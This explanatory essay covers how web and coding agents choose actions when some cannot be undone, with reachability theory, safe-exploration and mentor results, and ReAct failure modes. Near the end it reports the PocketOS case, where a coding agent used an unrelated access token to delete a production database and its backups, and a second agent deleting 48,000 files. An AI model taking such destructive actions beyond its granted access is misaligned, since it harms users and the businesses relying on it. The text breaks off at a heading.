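# Reactive agents, tree search and world-model planning when actions cannot be undone

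## Irreversible actions and three ways of choosing what to do

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions in an environment and observing the results. Many current agents run on a large language model (LLM) and use a web browser or a whole computer to click buttons, fill in forms, edit files and send messages. An agent can undo many of these actions, but not all of them. For example, it cannot undo a payment that has settled or an email that someone has read. How the agent chooses what to do matters a good deal when the action is irreversible.

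There are three common ways to choose an action. A *reactive agent* chooses each action based on what it observes now and what it has done so far. An agent that uses *tree search with real interactions* tries several courses of action in the actual environment, returns to an earlier point after each, and continues with the most promising. An agent that uses *model-based planning* has a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the state or observation that will follow an action. The agent compares the predicted outcomes and executes only the action it prefers.

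### One hotel room, three methods

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room in Ghent and wants to be able to cancel. The site offers the same room at two rates, each with its own "Reserve" button, and the cheaper rate is non-refundable. The site already has the user's card details, so clicking a button might complete the booking at once or might only open a form. The agent cannot tell which from the page.

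The reactive agent reads the page, the request and the record of its earlier steps, then clicks one button. It may reason in words about the two rates first, but it doesn't test any action before taking it. It finishes sooner than the other two agents would if it has understood the cancellation terms, but it discovers any misreading only from the next page, after it has clicked.

The tree-search agent clicks the first button and scores the resulting page with a *value function*, which estimates how likely a state is to lead to success. The agent then returns to the list of rates, a step called *backtracking*, and does the same with the second button. This works well when both buttons open forms, because the agent has compared two real pages. But if the first button completes a booking, the browser's back button returns the agent to the list of rates without cancelling the booking, and trying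 the second button then leaves the user with two rooms.

Before clicking, the model-based agent uses its world model to predict the page behind each of the two buttons. It then scores the predictions and clicks once, so the user ends up with one booking at most. That booking may be the wrong one if the predictions are inaccurate. For example, a world model with no data on this site's one-click checkout may predict that both buttons lead to a harmless form.

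### States, actions and observations

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a web environment with four symbols. *S* is the set of states, where a state covers everything that can affect what happens next, including the records on the site's servers. *A* is the set of actions. *T* is the transition function, which takes a state *s* and an action *a* and returns the next state, *T*(*s*, *a*). The next state is sometimes partly random because pages change on their own. *O* is the observation function, which maps a state to what the agent can see of it, such as the page's text, buttons and address. A *policy*, usually written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action based on what it knows.

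Web agents work under *partial observability*, meaning they see only *O*(*s*), not the whole state *s*. They usually can't see how many rooms are left, for instance. In the example above, the list of rates looks the same before the purchase as it does after the agent has booked and pressed "back", so the agent can distinguish these two states only from its history.

The three methods differ in how, if at all, they obtain *T*(*s*, *a*) before committing to an action. The reactive agent does without it, tree search obtains it by executing *a*, and model-based planning replaces it with a learned approximation. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes this approximation as sim(*o*, *a*), using an observation *o* because the agent cannot access the full state. Even a world model that reads pages perfectly can therefore predict wrongly when the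 outcome depends on something the page does not show.

Dihan and colleagues also divide each state into two parts. *Temporary state* includes the scroll position, the open tabs and the page contents currently displayed. *Persistent state* outlasts the page or the session, and includes server records, cookies and data that the browser keeps on disk. They call an action *destructive* if it changes persistent state. If a shop keeps its customers' baskets on a server, adding a kettle to the basket is destructive by this definition, even though removing it undoes the change.

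An agent can permanently lose temporary state that matters, such as an unsaved draft, without changing anything on a server. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) typed made-up drafts into test pages, closed the tab and tried to reopen it. Unsaved text in an ordinary text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor did not come back in any of the three. The browsers ran under different settings, so these results can't be used to rank them.

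As Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design*, an agent can always discard its recent reasoning and start again from an earlier point in its record, but doing so does not undo its changes to the outside world.

### What it takes to undo an action

An action is reversible if the agent can get back to where it was. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give this a precise form. Let *N*π(*x*; *y*) be the number of steps that a policy π takes to get from state *x* to state *y*. The reachability of *y* from *x* is then

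*R*(*x*; *y*) = maxπ *P*(*N*π(*x*; *y*) < ∞),

the highest probability, over all policies, of ever arriving. Say the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and lands in *s*′. If *R*(*s*′; *s*) is 1, some policy is certain to lead back. If it is 0, none ever does. A second version of the measure discounts each step of the return journey, so that an action whose reversal takes fifty clicks counts as less reversible than one whose reversal takes a single click.

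Taken literally, the definition makes every action on a live website irreversible, because each action adds a line to the server's log and time passes. Anyone applying it must decide which features of the state count. When Waghmare and Sufi tested undo commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, they compared the files and the current position in the project's history but ignored Git's internal logs. An *irreversible action* is therefore one after which no available sequence of actions restores the earlier state in the respects that matter.

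*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), a paper on automated planning, defines an action as *uniformly* reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes it whatever the state was beforehand. Ticking an empty checkbox is uniformly reversible, but changing the number of guests to two is not, because the agent has to know the old number to restore it.

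The discussion so far leaves out the cost of undoing an action. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) ask whether an agent can undo an action within a given budget, using a shopping agent as an example. Every action costs 1 unit, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. After adding an item to the basket, the agent can undo this for at most 1 unit. After placing an order, if the item has not shipped, the agent can cancel, search for the item again and put it back in the basket, for 3 units. If the item has shipped, the agent must return it instead of cancelling, which brings the total to 12. The agent does not control whether the item ships first, so it must allow for a cost of 12.

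Even that figure is optimistic, because the item may sell out before the agent gets it back into the basket. The agent then has to search and try again, with no upper limit on the number of attempts. The order still counts as reversible under the theory, which assumes that any possible outcome will eventually occur if the agent keeps trying. That may be reasonable for mass-produced goods, but it is a poor assumption for a particular hotel room on a particular night, since the room may never come free again.

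Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. Some have an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the agent can then delete. Some have no inverse but allow a *compensating action*, which makes up for the effect of the first, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee or a sender follows a mistaken email with a correction. Others, such as settling a transfer or deleting the only copy of a document, allow neither. *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses nearly the same scale, from an unsubmitted checkbox to a deleted account archive. Waghmare and Sufi insert another class for damage that only another person or an outside process can repair, as when a guest has to phone the hotel and plead for a refund.

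The boundaries depend partly on cost. Zhai and colleagues count an action as irreversible even when compensation exists, if it would cost too much, and that threshold depends on who bears the cost. They also prove that no planner can avoid the cost of compensating for an action that the agent has already taken and needs to reverse. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that a better planner can help only before the action, because recovery afterwards depends on the available tools.

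An agent sometimes has to take an irreversible action to reach its goal. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, so a rule against all irreversible actions would forbid it. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2005) classifies planning problems by whether steps can be undone and whether the goal stays within reach. In some problems, the agent can retrace every step. In others, which Hoffmann calls harmless, some steps cannot be undone but the agent can still reach the goal from every state. The rest contain dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. The worst dead ends are those that the planner's estimate of the remaining distance fails to detect, because the search can continue into them.

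A *trap* is a state, or set of states, that the agent cannot leave and from which it cannot reach the goal or high reward. If the user's budget covers one room and the agent has spent it on the non-refundable rate, the agent is in a trap. An *ergodic* environment has no traps because the agent can reach every state from every other state.

### Deadlines, onlookers and the cost of waiting

The same click can belong to different classes depending on the rate and the date. Booking.com's developer guide *Cancellation policies* describes flexible rates, which a traveller can cancel free of charge until a deadline, such as seven days before arrival or noon on the day of arrival, and partially refundable rates, which always carry a cancellation fee, such as the first night or half the total price. The company's *Cancellation policy codes* also includes a non-refundable type with a 100% penalty.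 An agent might press the same buttons in all three cases, and a flexible booking changes class when its deadline passes.

Whether a purchase can be undone also depends on the law. According to *distance travel sales*, a page from Belgium's economy ministry (FPS Economy), a consumer who buys at a distance usually has at least fourteen days to withdraw, but has no such right for a hotel room, plane ticket or rental car booked for a fixed date. The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) also contains the exemption for accommodation. So a user in Ghent could return a suitcase that the agent ordered by mistake, but might have to pay for a hotel room it booked by mistake.

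Other people can also make an action impossible to undo. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting a public message meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because its readers still know what it said. Restoration can also do damage. If a colleague has edited a file since the agent's mistake, putting the old copy back erases the colleague's work.

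Waiting is not a safe default either. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a vase on a conveyor belt that will fall and break unless the agent removes it. In the hotel example, someone else may take the last refundable room while the agent deliberates. This risk is a disadvantage of slow methods of choosing, including careful ones. Changes the agent didn't cause also complicate the definition of reversibility, since they can make the earlier state unreachable. An agent told to keep its starting state reachable could have reason to take a dish off a sushi belt before the customer eats it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

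### Where the three-way division comes from

Gu and colleagues divided web agents into reactive agents, tree search with real interactions, and model-based planning, using a diagram in which each node is a web page. They did so while arguing for their own model-based planner, WebDreamer. They argued that live websites contain too many irreversible actions for backtracking to be dependable. For example, on Amazon alone a user can submit an order, create an account or change privacy settings. The division is still useful, but Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, use a different one: agents that decide step by step, agents that search a tree, and agents that write a full plan before acting. The last kind has no obvious place in the scheme of Gu and colleagues.

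Real systems also mix the methods. *GATS* (2026) presents a planner that runs tree search inside a world model, so it can branch and backtrack without taking real actions during the search. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats world models and search as closely related because a search needs something to search over. *ActionEngine* (2026) observes that web agents with world models still alternate between reasoning and execution at every step, much as reactive agents do. The term "tree search" alone does not specify whether the search has changed anything in the user's account, so the addition "with real interactions" is worth keeping, even though it is clumsy.

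These methods, and mixtures of them, can be compared by how many real actions the agent takes before it knows their consequences. A reactive agent takes one action and learns the result from the next page. Tree search takes at least one for every branch it tries, including branches it later abandons, and may take more to backtrack. Model-based planning takes one after predicting its result, though the prediction may be wrong.

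## Why learning by trial fails when some mistakes are permanent

Tree search with real interactions is a form of learning by trial, since the agent finds out what an action does by taking it. Researchers in *reinforcement learning* (RL), where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, have proved that many methods of learning by trial eventually find good behaviour. Most of these proofs assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. If it can't, the same methods can lead it into a trap, and no method that learns only by trying things can guarantee that the agent will avoid one.

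### What exploration guarantees assume

RL theory usually describes the environment as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent doesn't know at first where its actions lead or what rewards they bring, so it has to explore. One well-known algorithm, R-MAX, attaches a bonus as large as the environment's highest reward to every transition the agent doesn't yet know well. The agent therefore heads for unfamiliar places and stays only if they turn out to be good.

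Learning by trial works in an ergodic environment because the agent can always leave a disappointing place. But in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, when most physical systems would break before an agent had usefully explored them. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot take off again.

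Resets can stand in for ergodicity, the property that an agent can get from any state to any other. Typical RL experiments return the environment to a starting state every 100 to 1,000 steps, according to *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021). For example, a robot learning to close a door needs the door opened again before each attempt. A simulator can do this automatically, but in a real kitchen a person has to do it. When Sharma and colleagues made resets rarer, standard algorithms struggled and often got stuck in one part of the environment. A robot cannot repair some situations at all, such as when its arm pushes an object out of reach.

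Resets also affect which behaviour looks best. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, less 1 point per time step. It can take a direct route of 10 steps through a crowd, where on average one trip in a hundred ends with somebody permanently wrecking the robot, or a safe route of 20 steps that avoids the crowd. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, so an experimenter who replaces the robot after every accident would find the direct route better. A robot that cannot be replaced has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips on the direct route. On these figures, the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips.

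Baumann and colleagues take a stricter sense of "ergodic" from an older textbook, in which every fixed policy must eventually settle into a single set of states, wherever the agent starts. Two rooms joined by an open door are not ergodic in this sense, because an agent whose policy is to stay put never leaves the room it started in. They are ergodic in the looser sense used here, because the agent could walk through the door. The looser sense is the relevant one for permanent mistakes.

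### Heaven or Hell

Without ergodicity or resets, even a very small problem can defeat any learner. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe one called "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has observed indicates which is which.

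The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the total reward that some reference policy would have collected minus the total that the agent collected. Suppose each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1 and each step in Hell gives 0. After *T* steps, an agent that chose wrongly has a regret of *T* − 1, because the rewards differ on every step after the first. The problem has two versions, identical except that the actions are swapped, and any rule for choosing, even a coin toss, has a probability of at least one half of choosing wrongly in at least one of them. Its expected regret in that version is at least (*T* − 1)/2, so the average regret per step does not approach zero as *T* grows. A more intelligent agent does no better, because it has no evidence about which action leads to Heaven before it chooses.

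Adding a third action that keeps the agent in place and gives a middling reward doesn't restore the guarantee. An agent that always takes this action is safe but never reaches Heaven, so its regret still grows in proportion to *T*. With resets, the problem is trivial because the agent can try each action once and lose at most one episode.

Some theorists define the problem away by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

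### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this forgiving standard is dangerous to meet. Let *h* be the agent's history, meaning everything it has done and observed so far, and let *V*π(*h*) be the future reward that it can expect from that point under its policy π. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let *V*opt(*h*) be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

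*V*opt(*h*) − *V*π(*h*) → 0 with probability 1

as the history grows longer. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision, which includes environments with traps, hidden states and rules that change over time.

*V*opt(*h*) and *V*π(*h*) are both measured from the same history *h*, which includes all the agent's past mistakes. Once the agent is in a trap, *V*opt(*h*) is as low as *V*π(*h*), so the difference is zero and the agent counts as optimal.

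The theorem's one assumption about the true environment is that no course of action makes the agent's value approach 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this No Heaven. Under this assumption, they prove that for any event, with probability 1, either a strongly asymptotically optimal agent makes it happen or it becomes inaccessible. An event has become inaccessible unless some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often in which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with probability above some fixed ε.

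The proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose that the agent carries out some plan only *n* times, such as driving off a certain cliff, although the situation in which it could do so keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent carries out the plan once more, and then pays the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and it is consistent with everything the agent ever observes.
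3. In the second environment, carrying out the plan has a value of 1. The agent never does so again, so its own value there is the same as in the real environment, where No Heaven keeps it below 1.
4. The agent therefore falls short of the optimum in the second environment by some fixed margin, infinitely often. This contradicts strong asymptotic optimality, so the agent must in fact carry out every computable plan infinitely often, from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
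5. If an event remains accessible, one of those plans causes it with a probability of at least ε each time. The chance that the event has still not happened after *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)^*n*, which goes to zero.

Suppose the event is the agent's destruction. Then either the agent is destroyed, or it becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its ordinary abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

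Relaxing the standard further makes little difference. An agent that only has to be optimal on average over time still causes every event either to happen or to lose *regular* accessibility, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time. The best-known agents that meet either standard try everything even when the No Heaven assumption is false. One of them, which uses Thompson sampling, repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

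An agent can escape the theorem by giving up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues mention AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by its probability and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI may stop exploring, which they illustrate with a simplified agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the moment never comes. At first, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. The expected value of another try is then less than 0.46, below the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops trying.

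An agent that avoids any action that might do permanent harm may miss a better reward forever. One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

An agent that starts with some knowledge has more options. In one line of work that Plaut and colleagues describe, the agent knows in advance exactly which actions are catastrophic. In another, it knows one fully safe policy and is periodically reset. These are strong assumptions, because much of the difficulty is finding out what is dangerous.

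Moldovan and Abbeel assume less. Their agent has a *belief*, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can get back to its home state with a probability of at least δ. In symbols, an exploration policy πo is δ-safe if there is a return policy πr such that

E[*P*(the agent reaches *s*0 from *S*T by following πr)] ≥ δ,

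where *s*0 is the home state, *S*T is the state in which the recall finds the agent, and the average E covers both the possible environments and the agent's possible paths under πo. This resembles the reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues, but here the agent is uncertain about the environment, and one return policy has to serve for every environment it considers possible.

Three simpler definitions fail, as Moldovan and Abbeel show with small counterexamples:

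- Listing forbidden states isn't enough, because the same action in the same state can belong to a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent repeats it.
- Requiring that some way home exists in each possible environment isn't enough either. The agent may know that one of two paths leads home without knowing which.
- Averaging the possible environments first can hide the danger. A door that is either always open or always locked, with even odds, averages out to a door that opens on half of all attempts. Anyone who keeps pushing the average door gets through, but nobody gets through a locked one.

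Ideally, a planner would search all the δ-safe policies for the one that explores best. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even identifying these policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for every large problem. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. They turn this problem into a map where the agent can leave a place only if the variable attached to it has the right value, and the way home leads through one of three places for every condition. The agent doesn't know the values, so it has a chance of getting home only if some assignment satisfies all the conditions. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether an outing was safe could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

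They get round this with a stricter test that a computer can run quickly. It uses the average environment but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. The result never exceeds the true probability of getting back, so every policy that passes at level δ is δ-safe. The planner first works out the best way back from each state, then looks for the best exploration policy that passes. However, the test also rejects some safe policies. In one small grid world, it overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

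Moldovan and Abbeel tried this in a 15,000-step simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get trapped in a crater. It started with a coarse height map from orbit and measured nearby heights more precisely as it moved. They scored each run by how much it reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of the height map.

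| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The rover without a safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Some caution therefore improved exploration, though among the constrained rovers, the one with the loosest constraint learned the most. A safety level of 1 was impossible on this terrain. A rover that used the average environment without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained rover, even at a safety level of 0.98.

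This result comes from one patch of simulated ground, and few people would consider a 30% risk of getting stranded safe. The algorithm also treats the rover's current position as the new home at every step, so δ limits the risk of each plan, not of the whole expedition. The method depends on the rover being able to see a slope before driving down it. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that an agent must be able to learn about an action before taking it. Later researchers have trained agents to predict which actions they can reverse, or to perform their own resets, so that they depend less on a map.

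### Asking a mentor

An agent can also learn that an action is dangerous from someone who already knows. After their negative result, Cohen and colleagues present an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose the action whenever it would otherwise explore. The mentor need not be an expert at the task but must be trustworthy about the danger.

Mentee is more likely to defer the more it expects to learn, about both the environment and the mentor, from letting the mentor act for the next few steps. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee's expected reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, but they do not prove that Mentee is safe overall. When it isn't deferring, it takes the action that looks best, and a wrong generalisation can still destroy it.

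An approximation of Mentee ran on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

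Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often an agent must ask a mentor for help when each decision carries some chance of catastrophe and the agent has to survive *T* decisions in a row. The agent never observes these chances and learns only by asking what the mentor would do. It can apply advice from one situation to a similar one. If the mentor's choice in situation *x*′ is safe there, it is nearly as safe in a similar situation *x*, and the loss of safety is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

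Even so, their first result is negative. If an algorithm's number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, then for large *T* there is an environment in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the algorithm is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They construct it by dividing the possible situations into many small sections and tossing a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right. The agent therefore learns nothing about one section from advice about another. There are more sections than the agent has questions, so in most of them it can only guess.

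Each wrong guess carries very little risk, because the sections are small, but the risks add up. With a million decisions, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* = 1, the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of getting through all of them is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The second result is positive but also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how complicated a set of rules is. The agent's total chance of catastrophe can then approach the mentor's as *T* grows, while the share of decisions on which it asks the mentor goes to zero.

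Plaut and colleagues later extended this to MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets, where the agent must also collect reward. Their agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do. Before taking a predicted action, it finds the most similar state in which the mentor recommended that action when asked earlier. If that state is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help again. They measure regret against a mentor who starts from the same state and acts independently, so an agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven accumulates regret at every step.

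Leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors, they prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)),

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Per step, both go to zero, but the speed depends heavily on *n*. With one dimension and a million steps, the formula allows questions on about 3% of steps. With ten dimensions, it allows them on about 53%, and getting down to 1% would take 10^44 steps. These are upper limits, and an actual agent might ask less often. Plaut and colleagues themselves say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

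### What carries over to a pretrained agent

An LLM agent told to book a hotel room differs from the agents in these theorems because it has read a great deal about hotels before it starts, and it stops when the task is done. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that meet a standard of optimality in every environment, which booking a room doesn't require. The theorem also doesn't specify how soon the harm comes, so it implies nothing in particular about an agent's first thirty clicks. Cohen and colleagues expect the problem to persist as AI advances, and they say their result covers any agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. That description is too broad, because AIXI rules out no computable environment and can still stop exploring, as they point out.

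Heaven or Hell carries over because it takes only one step, but evidence can limit the problem. For example, a pretrained agent can interpret the words "non-refundable" next to a button. If the page instead gives no sign whether a click completes the booking or opens a form, the agent can rely only on its experience of other sites. That experience is much better than nothing, but its value depends on how closely those sites resemble this one. Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee has the same weakness, since a policy that is 98% safe according to a mistaken belief may not be safe at all.

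The last step of the Cohen proof also applies to tree search, because it requires only repetition. If a search executes 20 untested actions for one task, each with an independent 1% chance of permanent harm, the chance of at least one such harm is 18%. A finite budget limits this risk for one task, but over 1,000 tasks the same system would cause about 200 permanent harms, spread over many users. The operator might hardly notice them in an average success rate, much like an experimenter who keeps replacing the delivery robot.

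The results on asking for help probably overstate the difficulty for a pretrained agent in some ways and understate it in others. The agents studied start with no data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial data set would considerably reduce the number of questions. The negative result also assumes an environment where the right action changes arbitrarily between neighbouring situations, and booking sites are more regular. But the positive result for MDPs assumes that the agent observes the full state and can measure exactly how unfamiliar that state is. A web agent sees only part of the state, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an unsolved problem in machine learning.

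The mentors in these theorems choose actions themselves, whereas a deployed agent with a confirmation prompt asks the user to approve an action it has already chosen. Cohen and colleagues think it is better for a mentor to block dangerous actions than to choose actions, provided the mentor can recognise the dangerous ones. They doubt that mentors can do this in complex environments, where a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar and would not see the danger if an agent proposed it.

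## Reactive agents, which act on one observation at a time

The agents in the theorems above take untested actions to learn from them. A reactive agent does not act in order to learn, but it too finds out what an action does only after taking it.

### Reasoning, acting and observing

Many web agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of that name. At step *t*, the agent chooses its next action based on its context,

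*c*t = (*o*1, *a*1, *o*2, *a*2, …, *o*t),

which lists every observation and action so far. Yao and colleagues let the language model add another kind of entry, a *thought*, which is text that the model writes for its own later use. In their notation, the set of available actions grows from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought changes the context but not the environment, so it brings back no new observation. When the model picks an action from *A*, a program executes it and adds the result to the context as the next observation.

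In the hotel example, a thought might be "the user wants to be able to cancel, so the second rate fits". The agent then clicks the button for that rate, and its next observation is the page that loads, whether that is a form or a receipt.

Yao and colleagues tested the method with PaLM-540B, a Google language model, showing it a few worked examples of each task. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the model solved 71% of 134 games with their best prompt, against 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products, adding thoughts raised the success rate from 30% to 40%. Human experts reached 60%, and they looked at many more products and rephrased their searches more often.

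Researchers disagree about how much ReAct's thoughts contributed to its performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance in tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resemble the task, and reports that small changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, could make performance worse.

The loop is fast because the agent follows a single path, without exploring branches or backtracking. A booking that needs eight clicks takes about eight real actions if all goes well. Trying fewer actions is also a safety advantage over tree search, since untried actions can do no harm. But the agent commits to each action it takes, and the original experiments could not show the consequences. Yao and colleagues warned that agents with wider access might do harm, and they deliberately chose environments without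 dangerous actions, so the model could not make real purchases in WebShop or edit Wikipedia.

### Short-sighted, compounding and repeated mistakes

Shahnovsky and Dror describe step-by-step agents as searching to a depth of one. The agent compares the actions available on the current page, picks one, and repeats this on the next page. An action that looks good on the current page can lead to a state that is hard to leave.

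In an example from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent should check that such a seat exists before cancelling, but some agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat and told the user that the rebooking had failed. Cancelling was a reasonable next step towards the goal, and the user had mentioned it first, but it left the user with no flight.

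Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent makes a mistake on 2% of its steps, independently each time, it completes 30 steps without a mistake only 55% of the time. This calculation overstates the problem when mistakes can be undone, because the agent sees the result of each action and can correct itself. Shahnovsky and Dror measured how often agents did so on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. They ran a step-by-step agent and one that wrote a full plan in advance, both using the small model GPT-4o-mini, and compared their actions with those of a person doing the same task. Both agents returned to the person's route after only about a third of their deviations. Some of the other deviations may have been acceptable alternative routes rather than uncorrected errors.

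A long context can also cause what Shahnovsky and Dror call context drift, in which recent text gradually outweighs the original goal in the agent's decisions. A condition from the first message, such as "I want to be able to cancel", may have little influence by the time the agent reaches the payment page.

Agents also repeat themselves. In a sample of ReAct's failures on a question-answering test, Yao and colleagues classed 47% as reasoning errors, a category that includes getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. They suspected that these loops came from always taking the model's most likely next word. Shahnovsky and Dror counted about a fifth of the actions of both their agents as repetitions. Some repetition is legitimate, such as scrolling down twice, and some is harmless, such as looking up the same Wikipedia article twice.

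*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. This might happen if the confirmation page fails to load, and the agent sees the same "Buy" button as before and concludes that its click did not register. Its context still contains the first click, but not whether the click worked. A reactive agent can check email for a receipt, as a person might, but only if checking looks like a better next action than clicking again.

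### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

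According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found login details that did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also gave full control over Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

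The most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day was a Saturday, and customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars whose bookings no longer existed. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete and reproduces Crane's post announcing it on 27 April, three days after the deletion. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, also says that the customer has all its data back. Railway could reverse the deletion but not the disruption on Saturday. Neither the agent nor PocketOS could reverse the deletion, so it belongs to the class that Waghmare and Sufi reserve for damage that only an outsider can repair.

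When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This "confession", which news reports emphasised, is weak evidence about the cause because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question that assumed it was at fault. The sequence of actions is better evidence, and it shows that the agent deleted a volume without establishing what was on it.

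A second case is less well documented. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a developer's files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, apparently about the same incident, attributes the deletion to junctions, links that make a folder in one place appear in another. A program that follows such a link while deleting can erase files outside the folder it was supposed to clear.

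### Asking the user, and deciding when to ask

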